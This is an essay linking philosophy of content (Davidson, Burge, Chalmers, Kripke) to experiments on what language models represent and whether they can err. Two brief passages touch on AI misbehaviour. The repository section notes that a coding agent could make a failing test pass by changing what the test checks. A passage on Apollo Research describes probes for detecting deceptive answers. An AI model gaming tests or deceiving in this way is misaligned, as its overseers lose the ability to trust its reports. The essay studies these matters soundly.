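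The researchers doubted that a probe could establish whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, because a probe can often read several variables from the same activations without showing which of them the network uses. Instead, they trained the network a little further on new tasks and looked at how it generalised. If it had organised what it learned around masses, distances and velocities, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on them.

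Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple model that received the true masses, distances and velocities.

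The researchers also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and asked it to fill in the remaining values. The results were mostly poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the values were forces, and they used only five solar systems, so this is weak evidence even about those models, which newer ones have since replaced.

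In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and the network never fully learned which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. When given only two positions, it encoded the force instead, with an R² of about 0.999.

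These are probe results, so they don't show that the networks use either quantity. When a network is given only two positions, the force may also be readable simply because the network predicts well, since the next position and the previous two together almost determine the planet's acceleration. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a network can predict orbits by Kepler's method or by Newton's, depending on how many past positions it is given. The network given more positions also made better predictions.

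The absurd formulas describe what the network produced after training on a new task. They are good evidence that the original network lacked a general grasp of the mechanics, but none of this shows that it had a false theory of gravity. A network that predicts orbits from ellipses may have no internal state that represents force, and in that case it doesn't misrepresent force, just as an astronomer before Newton wasn't wrong about the value of G.

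Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of the same weakness in Othello. Networks that almost always predicted legal moves tended, on new tasks, to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The taxi network suggests one way this could happen. It encoded intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, so further training on one could easily carry over to another. But the Othello networks also retained information about the board beyond which moves were legal. On the new task of saying which colour had more discs, a network first trained to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training.

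### Is there a marker of truth?

A more ambitious project is to find a state in a language model that marks statements as true, whatever they are about. Researchers usually feed the model simple statements, some true and some false, and train a probe to sort them. But true statements usually have other properties in common. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is true, but it is also likely to occur in text, widely believed, and the answer a rater would approve. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still sort most such statements correctly.

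The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann pressed this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They tested two existing kinds of probe and found that both failed in basic ways. A probe that had learned to sort plain statements often did badly on statements containing "not", which shouldn't happen if it had found truth. One kind of probe used no labels, but looked for a feature that took opposite values for a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that other properties also reverse this way, such as being commonly believed. If most people believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, then most people don't believe that it isn't.

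They left open the possibility that models have beliefs. They argued that keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict text, and that we need experiments to find out whether a model does this.

Later work has separated truth from likelihood better than from common belief. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims, and it was poor at sorting true statements from false ones. The probes that did sort them were therefore presumably detecting something besides likelihood. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the model's activations for a false statement towards those for true ones, the model tended to treat the statement as true, which is evidence that it uses this information. But their statements were simple and uncontroversial, and they acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish truth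 from common belief.

Common misconceptions would partly test whether a probe has found what is true or just what most people say, because most people are wrong about them. However, a model's training data usually includes the experts' corrections too, so a probe that passed might have found what authoritative sources write. Testing the model on a change missing from its training data wouldn't help either. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, the model would still mark "Warsaw is the capital" as true, and whether the marker was wrong would again depend on what training had selected it for. A probe can find the marker, and an intervention can show that the model uses it, but neither can show what training selected it for.

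In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained linear probes to distinguish honest from deceptive responses in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes caught most of the deceptive answers in their tests, but the researchers did not think them reliable enough to serve as a robust defence. Such a probe is meant to detect when a model gives one answer while its internal states favour another. There would be no reason to expect it to flag the wrong title GPT-4o gave for Kalai's dissertation if the model had no better title stored in its weights.

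## What would give a model objects in common with people?

When a child looks at a table and says "table", light from the table has formed an image on her retina, and the image has set off activity in her brain. This happens nearly every time she sees a table, so a record of when she says the word wouldn't show whether it is about the table, the image or the brain activity. Othello-GPT raises a similar problem because its internal state can match both a list of moves and the wooden board on which people played them. If the child's word is about the image on her retina, she is right whenever that image occurs, even if a painted stage set produced it. We can disagree with her about the table only if her word is about the table.

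### Davidson's triangle

In *Externalisms*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argues that nothing about the child alone determines what the child's perceptual beliefs are about. Another philosopher, Tyler Burge, had proposed that the normal cause of a perceptual belief determines its content. Davidson objects that the normal cause could be anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the Big Bang, which helped cause everything since.

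Davidson's own solution adds a second creature. Suppose A and B often see cows together, and A says "Cow" when B says "Vache". The same cow causes both responses, even though A and B have different retinal images and receive different particles of light. Davidson calls this triangulation, because the two lines of sight meet at the cow.

Davidson also describes watching a lioness stalk a gazelle. We assume she is responding to the gazelle partly because it catches our own attention. If a second lioness joins the hunt, we can look for a cause common to both animals' responses, which makes us less dependent on our own choice of cause. But we are still the ones comparing their responses. That changes when the lionesses cooperate to corner the gazelle, because each then watches the other as well as the prey. Davidson thinks a triangle of this kind is necessary for thought, but not sufficient.

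Davidson's triangle supports two separate arguments. One is about location, and holds that only a second creature can fix how far along the chain of causes the object lies. The other is about error. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must understand that a belief can be false.
2. It can understand this only if its experience gives it some use for the distinction between true and false.
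3. Only communication with another creature gives it that use.
4. So a creature that has never communicated has no beliefs.

Davidson compares a solitary creature to someone bolted to the ground, who can't work out how far away things are because he can't look at them from a second position, which is what another speaker provides.

Error in this sense requires more than a difference in behaviour. If someone puts a fake cow in the field and only one person still says "Cow", Davidson thinks there is room for error but not yet an error. That person may be disposed to say "Cow" in response to cows and fakes alike. The same is true of an image classifier that labels a plaster cow "cow". Its engineers call this a mistake because they compare the label with their own concept of a cow, but we would expect that label from a network that sorts cow-shaped things from everything else. Davidson therefore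 requires the creatures to notice each other's reactions, so that they can tell agreement from deviation themselves, as an onlooker could. He doesn't claim that this shows which of them is right, and whether the majority decides that is a separate question.

### Robinson and the frozen pond

Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, tests both arguments on a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone all his life and says "banana" when he sees a banana. On Davidson's view, there is no fact about whether the word is about the fruit or about its effects on his senses.

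Suppose Friday arrives on the island, and he and Robinson look at bananas together. Montminy compares Robinson looking at a banana and saying "banana" just before they met with Robinson doing the same afterwards, in otherwise identical circumstances. Since Davidson doesn't claim that meeting Friday would change how Robinson directs his attention, Montminy sees no reason why the word should be about the fruit only after the meeting. He concludes that a thinker must, at most, be able to triangulate, and need not have done so already.

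Someone who thinks content depends on history will find this less troubling. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two models with identical weights can differ in what their states represent, and Davidson could accept the same about Robinson before and after. But he would have to explain why this particular kind of history matters, since Robinson already had years of dealing with bananas.

Montminy also thinks that Robinson can discover his own mistakes. He can look from another angle, from which a stick that looks bent in water looks straight. His expectations can fail, as when every stone he has thrown into the pond has sunk, but one morning the pond is frozen and the stone bounces. He can also imagine another view, such as how a distant horse that seems to have three legs would look from the side. Ludwig makes the same point with what looks like a man on a hillside but proves, on a closer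 look, to be a small withered tree. A single thinker can look from different positions at different times, so the bolted man is a poor comparison for anyone who can move around.

Verheggen (2020) defends Davidson in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, arguing that a solitary creature would always be the only judge of its disagreements with itself, so whatever seemed right to it would be right. Two speakers can disagree about something in front of them and settle the matter without relying on either one's word.

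The frozen pond is a difficult case for this defence, because the stone bounced whatever Robinson thought. Verheggen could reply that only Robinson decides whether to describe this as the same pond, or as a stone failing to sink. But two people can also agree on a bad description. A second person's response helps Robinson because he can't revise it just by changing his mind, but the same is true of the stone's bounce. Communication may well be the usual way to learn that one can be wrong, but it is much less clear that it is the only way.

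### How much does a second creature settle?

Ludwig doubts that a second creature does much to fix the object either. He imagines two people who exclaim at the same moment while watching the television news. Their retinas are different, but the screen, the signal, the studio and the distant event that the cameras filmed are all common causes of what they said. Watching every night wouldn't single out one of these causes, because similar chains of causes would lead to the screen each time. The same problem arises when one person says "Cow" and another says "Vache", since whatever produced the cow is also a common cause of both words.

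In practice, we choose the cause that we find salient and assume that the other person finds it salient too. Ludwig thinks Davidson can't appeal to this assumption, because Davidson wanted to explain what thoughts are using facts that don't already include anyone's thoughts. The assumption is also empirical, and Ludwig sees no guarantee that every possible thinker would find the same things salient. It is reasonable to make about other humans, but less so about animals that rely mainly on smell, or about a neural network. Two networks might both label a picture "cow" because they respond to the grass in it.

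Montminy offers a stranger alternative, that Robinson's "banana" might refer to stimulations originating from a banana. By definition, such a stimulation can come only from a banana, and every banana can produce one. So "There is a banana" is true in exactly the same circumstances whether the word refers to the fruit or to the stimulations. If Robinson adds that the banana is ripe, we can interpret "ripe" as meaning that the stimulation comes from something ripe. Friday's arrival doesn't rule this out, because we could reinterpret everything he and Robinson say about their common cause in the same way. Montminy thinks that reference is ambiguous in this way for everyone and that thought is possible despite the ambiguity, so he doesn't conclude that Robinson has no thoughts.

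Objective error is also possible on either interpretation. If Robinson took a wax fruit for a banana, he would be wrong on both, because the fruit isn't a banana and nothing that reaches his eyes from it originates from one. The ambiguity matters more in Ludwig's television example, because if the studio broadcast old film by mistake, a remark could be true of the screen but false of today's events.

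Verheggen divides the problem into two. The distance problem is how far along the causal chain the object lies, and the aspect problem is which feature of it matters, such as its being a cow, an animal or something brown. She thinks creatures without language can solve the distance problem by responding to each other and to the same thing, as the lionesses do. But she thinks only speakers can solve the aspect problem, because they have to be able to disagree about features of what is in front of them and agree on which ones count. In her view, Ludwig is wrong to look for a pattern that an outsider could detect, because the account makes sense only from the speakers' point of view and has to start by assuming that they have thoughts.

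That may be a fair reply on Davidson's behalf, since he never promised to reduce thought to something simpler. But it makes the triangle hard to use as a test. If we first have to assume that the participants have thoughts, we can't use the triangle to find out whether a chatbot is a participant.

### Burge's single animal

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge gives a rival account that needs no second creature. As a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, Burge begins with the fact that many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on a retina. A small disc nearby can cast the same image as a large disc farther away. The visual system has to derive the size, shape and position of things outside from this pattern, and psychologists try to discover the rules it follows.

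Burge's evidence that it succeeds is what psychologists call perceptual constancy, a capacity to represent something as the same even when its effects on the senses change a great deal. A car that drives away doesn't seem to shrink, even though its image on the retina does. A plate still looks round from the side, and a white cup still looks white in the shade. An amoeba that moves in response to light has no such capacity. We can explain its movement by the light that reaches its surface, so Burge says it registers light without perceiving anything. He holds that constancies are sufficient for perception, and conjectures that they are also necessary.

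On this account, an animal can on its own be wrong about the world. The Ames room has slanting walls but looks rectangular through a peephole, so a person who walks from one corner to the other seems to grow. Anyone who looks in misperceives that person's size, even if she has never compared what she sees with what others see. She doesn't need the concept of an error either. The processes that produce the illusion are automatic, and she doesn't carry them out or know the rules they follow.

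Burge argues that Davidson asks far too much of perceivers, since young children and many animals perceive things without any concept of truth. The reviewer agrees, but thinks Burge misreads Davidson as saying that representation depends on actual conversations between speakers, when Davidson described the basic triangle as coming before language. Burge and Davidson still disagree, because Davidson thought a creature needed company before its states could have any particular content.

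Montminy considers constancy too, and thinks it doesn't settle where the object is. Many different patterns of light will make Robinson say "banana", but we could list them all and say that he is responding to the list. Burge answers that a science of perception has to explain how animals eat, find their way and escape from danger, and that the fruit matters for those purposes but the list doesn't. That seems right for animals. A language model doesn't eat or flee, so extending Burge's answer to models would require a substitute for these activities, and the obvious candidate is whatever training rewarded.

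Burge would object to that substitution, because he thinks accuracy and usefulness are different kinds of success. A predator detector's false alarms could be useful, for example by making the animal stronger and more agile, but they would still be inaccurate, just as a false answer is still false when a rater approves it.

It is also hard to say which constancies count. A salmon finds the stream where it hatched largely by smell. Burge denies that it perceives the stream because, as far as anyone knows, it can't tell both the direction and the distance of anything by smell. The reviewer thinks Burge relies too much on vision. The salmon picks out one combination of odours from a constantly changing mixture and treats it as a sign of its home stream, which looks like another kind of constancy. The feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and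 in pictures also stayed the same while the input varied, so it may be relevant if the reviewer is right. On Burge's view, the feature would need to do something more like locating the bridge.

### Does thought need senses?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the claim that language models can't think because thinking requires senses, which they lack. This is a version of the view, which Burge's account might suggest, that a system without senses has no access to the world at all.

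Chalmers asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", which has never had any senses or even mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. We seem able to conceive of such a being, and Chalmers thinks this is a reason to believe it possible unless somebody can show a hidden connection between thought and the senses, which he does not find. Psychologists have good evidence that a concept such as red depends partly on sensory representation, but the evidence suggests that concepts such as two do not. Chalmers admits that this is far from conclusive, and someone who already thinks that all meaning starts with perception may doubt that the being we have conceived of is really a thinker.

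A pure thinker would have trouble thinking about particular things. It could form the thought that something causes its thoughts, but it arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama or about water, because it would have no connection with them. Chalmers therefore adds language and calls the result a pure thinker/talker. By receiving sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it can begin to think about Obama much as newspaper readers do. Its grasp of "red" would remain incomplete. It also couldn't point to something it sees and think "that", but it could borrow the word from someone else. If a speaker looks at a person and says "That person is hungry", the thinker/talker can then talk about that person.

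Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from being thinker/talkers, not that they are. If he is right, a model wouldn't need a camera to think about objects in general. To think about a particular object, it would still need some connection with that object, which other people's words can provide. Davidson would presumably reply that borrowing "that person" works only for someone who has already shared a few objects with other people directly.

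### A bicycle in four settings

These accounts lead to different conclusions about what people do with language models. The table below shows whether four cases meet three of the conditions that Davidson and Verheggen discuss. The object is a bicycle in the first three cases and a repository (a folder of program files with a record of every change) in the last. "Responding" here means no more than it does for the lionesses.

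| Case | Does the object affect both parties by separate routes? | Does each party respond to the other's responses? | Can something besides one party's word settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text about bicycles | No | No | No |
| A chat about the user's absent bicycle | No, only the user can see it | Yes | Only in part |
| A photograph of the bicycle | The photograph does, but the bicycle affects the model only through it | Yes | Yes for the photograph, less so for the bicycle |
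| A code repository | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Pretraining does the least to give a model objects in common with people. What the model shares most directly with the people who wrote its training data is the text itself, not the things the text describes. Bicycles, for example, affect the model only through what people wrote about them, and pretraining rewards the model for matching that text even where it contains a misprint. The writers never see the model's predictions, so they don't respond to them.

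However, thousands of people have described the Golden Gate Bridge independently, and their descriptions all trace back to the bridge itself. A network that learns from all of them has an advantage over one that learns from a single witness, because it can learn to treat different descriptions as signs of the same thing. This could support the borrowed reference that Chalmers allows. But the network's connection to the bridge still depends on writers, and it takes no part when they correct each other.

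Suppose a user tells a model that her bicycle brake squeaks, and the model suggests cleaning the rim. She does and reports that the brake still squeaks, so the model suggests something else. The user and the model are responding to each other, but the bicycle affects what the model writes only through her reports. If she has confused the front brake with the rear one, the model has no independent view of the bicycle that would reveal the mistake.

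The model can sometimes notice that something is wrong, though. If she writes that the wheel is 70 cm across and that one full turn carries the bicycle 3 metres, the two figures conflict, because a wheel that size measures about 2.2 metres around. The model could point this out, and each of them could check the arithmetic without taking the other's word for it, but she would have to measure the wheel again to find out which figure is wrong.

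A mechanic who gives advice by telephone is talking about a bicycle she can't see. Montminy considers how Davidson could account for such speakers, and the most promising answer he finds is that past triangulation has fixed what their words are about. The mechanic has triangulated by looking at bicycles with other people and discussing their brakes. A model that has learned only from text hasn't shared objects with people in this way. Verheggen requires only that a speaker have used some of her words in such situations, so a model would need to have triangulated on something, but not necessarily on bicycles.

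Montminy would ask instead whether the model is able to triangulate. It is hard to say what this means for a text-only model. Its developers could add a camera and train it further, but that would change its weights. We could then describe the result either as the same model using an ability it always had or as a new model with a new ability.

### Does the model use the picture?

If a user uploads a photograph of her bicycle, she and the model can respond to the same picture. When she says there is a crack in the frame and the model answers that it is a shadow, they can both check the same patch of the image. But this is Ludwig's television case, because the photograph and the bicycle are both common causes of their responses. If she had edited the crack out of the picture, the model could be right about the photograph and wrong about the frame. A second photograph from the other side would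 help, because a shadow, unlike a crack, would probably move. The model would also then be connected to the bicycle through two separate pictures.

All this assumes the picture affects the model's answer in the right way. If a model would have said the wheel was 70 cm across even without the picture, its answer reflects what bicycles are usually like rather than this one. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that accept images use them to estimate size. They took 70 photographs of kitchens, desks, streets and similar scenes, measured objects in them with a tape measure, and asked 331 questions such as how tall a microwave was. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true size.

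The researchers tested 12 models whose weights are public. They also asked the questions with a plain grey image, and again with no image at all. The three largest models scored as follows:

| Model | With the photograph | With a grey image | With text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.8% | 4.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.8% | 10.3% | 20.8% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 20.9% | 15.8% | 19.0% |

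Compared with text alone, adding the photograph raised Qwen3.5's score by 6 percentage points, Qwen3-VL's by 10 and InternVL3.5's by about 2. LLaVA-v1.6, one of the smaller models, did slightly worse with the photograph than without it. Qwen3.5 scored 26 points higher with the photograph than with the grey image, but that gap overstates the benefit of seeing the scene, because the grey image lowered the model's score far below what it achieved with no image.

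ChatGPT 5.5 received only the questions and got 36.9% right, more than any of the 12 models that could see the photographs. One person who looked at the photographs got 39.3%. The person had a larger advantage in average error, at 6.5 cm against ChatGPT's 9.5 cm, but a few very wrong answers can change that measure a lot.

The models made some use of the pictures. In one test, Meivar and colleagues greyed out everything except a single object. In 8 of the 12 models, accuracy was reliably lower, by as much as 20.3 points, when the visible object was the wrong one (such as a mug for a question about a microwave) than when it was the right one. A model that answered from the question alone would have scored the same in both cases. On a separate set of simpler photographs, each centred on one everyday object such as a chair or a shoe, the two Qwen models scored 43.6% and 38.9%, compared with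 32.4% for ChatGPT, which was given no images.

Other tests bear on Burge's account. When the researchers enlarged the visible object by 40%, the typical size estimate stayed the same in all 12 models. Size constancy would produce this result, but so would recognising a mug and recalling how big mugs usually are. An object on a grey background offers few clues about its distance, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Bending the whole photograph is more informative because it distorts perspective, which is one clue to distance. It reliably reduced accuracy in only one model. So there is little sign that these models work out size from the layout of a scene, as an animal with size constancy would have to.

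These results come from one unusual task. A single photograph doesn't determine how big an object is, so people also have to rely on what they know about microwaves. Models might still use a picture when asked what colour a bicycle is, and the researchers didn't give photographs to ChatGPT 5.5 or any other closed model. But the results show that supplying an image isn't enough to give a model and a person an object in common. A model asked how big the bicycle in a picture is might recognise that it's a bicycle and then answer from memory about bicycles in general. If the picture showed a child's bicycle, the answer would be false, since the user asked about that bicycle, but the bicycle's actual size would not have influenced the answer.

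### A repository that both can change

A code repository meets Davidson's conditions better than the photograph does, even though it involves no camera. A programmer and a model working as a coding agent can both open and edit the same file and see each other's changes. If the programmer says that a function handles an empty list correctly and the model writes that it crashes, either of them can run it to check. Whether it crashes depends on the code and the computer, not on what either has said. This is close to the kind of dispute that Verheggen thinks gives speakers the idea of an objective world.

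The repository also illustrates the distance problem. To work on a file, the model reads a copy of it into the text it is processing. If the programmer then changes line 40, the model's copy is out of date. If the model writes that line 40 still contains the old instruction, its statement is true of the copy but false of the file. The programmer would ordinarily take the statement to be about the file. The model's next edit also depends on what the file contains, and will fail or damage something if line 40 differs from the model's copy. When the model rereads the file and changes its plan, its behaviour makes more sense if we suppose that it was tracking the file all along. Montminy could still interpret every statement as being about copies made from the file, but the out-of-date statement would still be false if it were about the copy that the file would now produce.

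Burge's constancies matter little here, because a file has no lighting or viewing angle for the model to correct for. Chalmers's thinker/talker would manage quite well, since everything it needed would reach it as text. Running a function together with a programmer doesn't show whether the model understands that it can be wrong, because an ordinary program that automatically merges changes also responds to a programmer's edits.

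Even in the repository, there are limits to what the two parties can settle. A test shows what the code does with certain inputs, but somebody has to decide what the code should do. A model that has permission to edit the tests can also make a failing one pass by changing what it checks, and then the programmer is relying on the model's word unless they look at the record of changes. The repository also gives the two parties only its own contents in common. If it contained a program for fitting bicycles to their riders, every test could pass while the frame size stored for the user's own bicycle was wrong, and somebody would have to measure the frame to find out.

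## Is a mistake more than a departure from what others do?

Suppose the programmer asks the model for a function that adds two whole numbers, and all her tests use numbers below 57. A function that added those correctly but returned 5 whenever either number was 57 or more would pass every test. She would call it wrong, because she wanted addition. But if she had never considered those larger numbers, what makes it true that she wanted addition rather than the function she got? Kripke raised this puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His solution relied on other people, which suggests a mistake might be no more than a departure from what they do.

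### Plus and quus

Take someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a function called quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57. Kripke's sceptic imagines a function called quus, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, so the sceptic tells her that she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using "plus" as before. The same argument works for anyone, with a larger number in place of 57 if necessary, because everyone has added only finitely many numbers.

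The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic also grants that the speaker remembers her past perfectly and has access to every relevant fact about her own mind and behaviour. Kripke calls the suggestion about quus crazy, but if it is false, some fact ought to make it false. The sceptic claims that no such fact exists.

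The speaker might reply that she learned to add each column and carry. But she has also carried only finitely many times, so "carry" could have meant something that changes once the numbers reach 57. Adding the comment "returns the sum for all numbers" doesn't solve the same problem for the programmer, because someone who had always used "sum" for the results of quus could have written it too.

Kripke's argument applies beyond arithmetic. He defines a "tabair" as any table that isn't at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair that is. If a woman has never been to Paris, her past use of "table" fits both tables and tabairs. If she then visits the base of the tower and calls a table there a "table", she is right if she meant tables and wrong if she meant tabairs.

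The philosopher David Lewis thought the obvious reply was correct. On his view, adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quus is "worse by a disjunction", so addition is the better candidate for what she meant. For words such as "green", Lewis could appeal to real similarities between things, the kind that appear in laws of nature. Another philosopher, Paul Boghossian, sees no obvious way to extend that idea to mathematical functions.

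### What she would have answered

One might look instead at how she was disposed to answer. Even before anyone asked her about 68 + 57, she was presumably disposed to say 125, which seems to rule out quus.

However, some numbers are so long that she would die before finishing them. Her dispositions can't distinguish plus from a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without first changing, whereas she might need a brain the size of the universe to do the longest sums. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't say that she has the potential to do so now.

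Mistakes are a greater difficulty. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and has got it wrong, but his answers perfectly fit addition without carrying. If he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer to the question as he understands it. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever be disposed to make a mistake. This is the same disjunction problem that arose for the frog, with Smith's wrong answers in place of the pellets.

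Jared Warren has tried to exclude mistakes by counting only the answers people give stably in normal conditions, when they aren't drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. This excludes a tired accountant's mistakes, but not Smith's if he forgets to carry when well rested. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024) describes a further objection by Andrea Guardo, that Warren gives no reason why the accountant's rested answers should determine what she means, rather than her tired ones, which are just as much a part of what she is disposed to do. We can't reply that she is more often right when rested, because we would first need to know which function would make her right.

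Reiland also separates what a word means from what a mental state represents. People use words intentionally, so the meaning of "plus" has to guide a speaker and give her a reason for her answer, which a mere disposition can't do. Mental states in general don't have to provide this guidance, because acting intentionally already requires states that represent things. Kripke's point about guidance therefore doesn't count against theories that explain what a model's internal states represent by how training selected them.

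Those theories still have to rule out quus. If developers train a network only on sums of up to 20 digits, they reward it equally for matching plus and for matching a function that departs from plus at 21 digits. A defender could say that the outputs succeeded because they were sums, and that the longer description in terms of the other function explains nothing more. That may be right, but it is close to Lewis's reply and needs a similar defence.

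### Can everyone be wrong?

Kripke concluded that no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that she means plus. He proposed instead that other people may say she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and if her wrong answers look like attempts to follow their procedure. An answer of 115 to 68 + 57 looks like a forgotten carry, while 5 looks bizarre. Such judgments are useful, for example when choosing a grocer who will count out five apples as we would. Smith's 28 can then count as a mistake, because the rest of us answer 38 and correct him.

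This makes it hard to see how the rest of us could be mistaken. The philosopher Crispin Wright explained in 1980 that if communal agreement is the only authority on whether an individual uses words correctly, the community itself has no standard that it could fail to meet. John McDowell argued in 1984 that this consequence is unacceptable, because our judgments would then no longer be about how things are independently of our agreeing on them.

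Whole communities seem to make mistakes, even in arithmetic. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, and mathematicians accepted his figures for about seventy years. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson calculated π by another formula and found that Shanks had gone wrong at the 528th place. If agreement had made Shanks's digits correct, Ferguson would have been wrong until he persuaded the others.

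Kripke could agree that Shanks was wrong. He warned readers not to take him to mean that the right answer is, by definition, the one nearly everybody would give. That would just be a dispositional theory applied to a community instead of an individual, and communities also have limited time and make slips. He proposed conditions under which we may say that somebody means addition, and arithmetic still determines the value of 68 + 57. But we apply a rule when we say that somebody means addition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that the sceptic can reinterpret this rule too. Kripke therefore seems to need some fact about which rule the community follows, though he argued that there is no such fact about individuals.

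Another reply is that people who share a practice can treat their own answers as open to correction. The mathematicians who accepted Shanks's digits of pi also accepted methods of calculation that could overturn them. Ferguson got different digits using methods that they would have recognised. A community can therefore agree on a result that is wrong by the methods they agree on for checking it.

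This answers the objection for errors that somebody could find. The answer is less clear for an error that nobody will ever find, such as a slip in a calculation whose only copy burned before anyone checked it. If "correct" means "would survive all the checks people actually make", the burned calculation was correct. If it means "would survive checks that people carried out correctly", the definition assumes what it was meant to explain. People's willingness to revise shows that they treat being right as different from agreeing, but it doesn't explain what being right is.

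McDowell held that a person trained in a practice can apply a rule without first interpreting it, and that there is no more basic explanation of how. Agreement might then be necessary for anyone to mean addition, without being what makes a particular answer correct. Verheggen also gives up looking for a more basic explanation, though she starts from disagreement between speakers, not communal agreement. Kripke thought it desperate to treat meaning as a basic fact, because this leaves it mysterious what sort of fact it is.

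Whichever account is right, a community can change what its words mean without changing the things they describe. If everyone began to use "plus" for quus, the sentence "68 plus 57 is 5" would become true. But if they put 68 apples and then 57 more in an empty crate, it would still contain 125 apples, and anyone who used the sentence to plan for 5 apples would have misunderstood it.

### Addition beyond the trained length

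A model that learns from examples is in much the same position as Kripke's speaker, except that researchers can choose its past sums and then test it on longer ones. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained language models on 50,000 additions with numbers up to a certain length. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the results for four of the models after ordinary training on text:

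| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Two other small models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, never got more than 37% of even the shorter sums right, so we can learn little from their failure on longer ones about how they extended a rule.

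Extra help let Qwen3-0.6B handle longer numbers, but its accuracy still collapsed as the numbers grew. When Barman and colleagues added information about the numbers' digits and size to the model's input and training, its accuracy rose to 73.4% for numbers one or two digits longer and 10.4% for those three or four digits longer. Marking which digits belong in the same column worked better for the longest numbers, with 34.2% accuracy.

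They also gave Llama-3.1-70B the rule. They asked it whether every number in a list was positive and instructed it to assume "yes" and change to "no" at the first counterexample. Its accuracy improved on short and moderate lists but still collapsed on long ones. A written rule still has to be applied, as Kripke's speaker found when she appealed to her method of carrying.

### Finding a rule and applying it

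Barman and colleagues think success on a fixed set of problems can't show that a model has learned a general rule, so they propose testing two abilities separately. Abstraction is replacing particular quantities with variables to get a formula. Recursion is applying a procedure again to its own result.

The test of abstraction gave ten models 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to turn this into a formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89, uses 53 and sells the rest for $17 each. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problems almost equally well when asked directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but when they had to use their own formulas, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% and Qwen3-8B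 scored 72.0%.

The researchers then made the largest quantity in each problem 13 digits long. Qwen3-32B's score by formula fell to 43.5%, Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, and OLMo-2-32B got nothing right. Much of this drop is probably due to the arithmetic, since few people could reliably multiply such numbers in their heads either. Llama-3.1-70B found the right formula for more than 85% of the original problems. When Qwen3-32B received the same values for the variables without having to use its own formula, it scored 45.3%, close to the 43.5% it scored with it.

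In another test, the ten models had to judge whether a stated geometrical rule applied, for instance whether three points lay on a line. The right answer was yes half the time, so guessing would score about 50%. OLMo-2-32B got 57.4% right, but only 17.6% of its responses had both the right answer and sound reasoning. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.0% and 69.0% on the same two measures.

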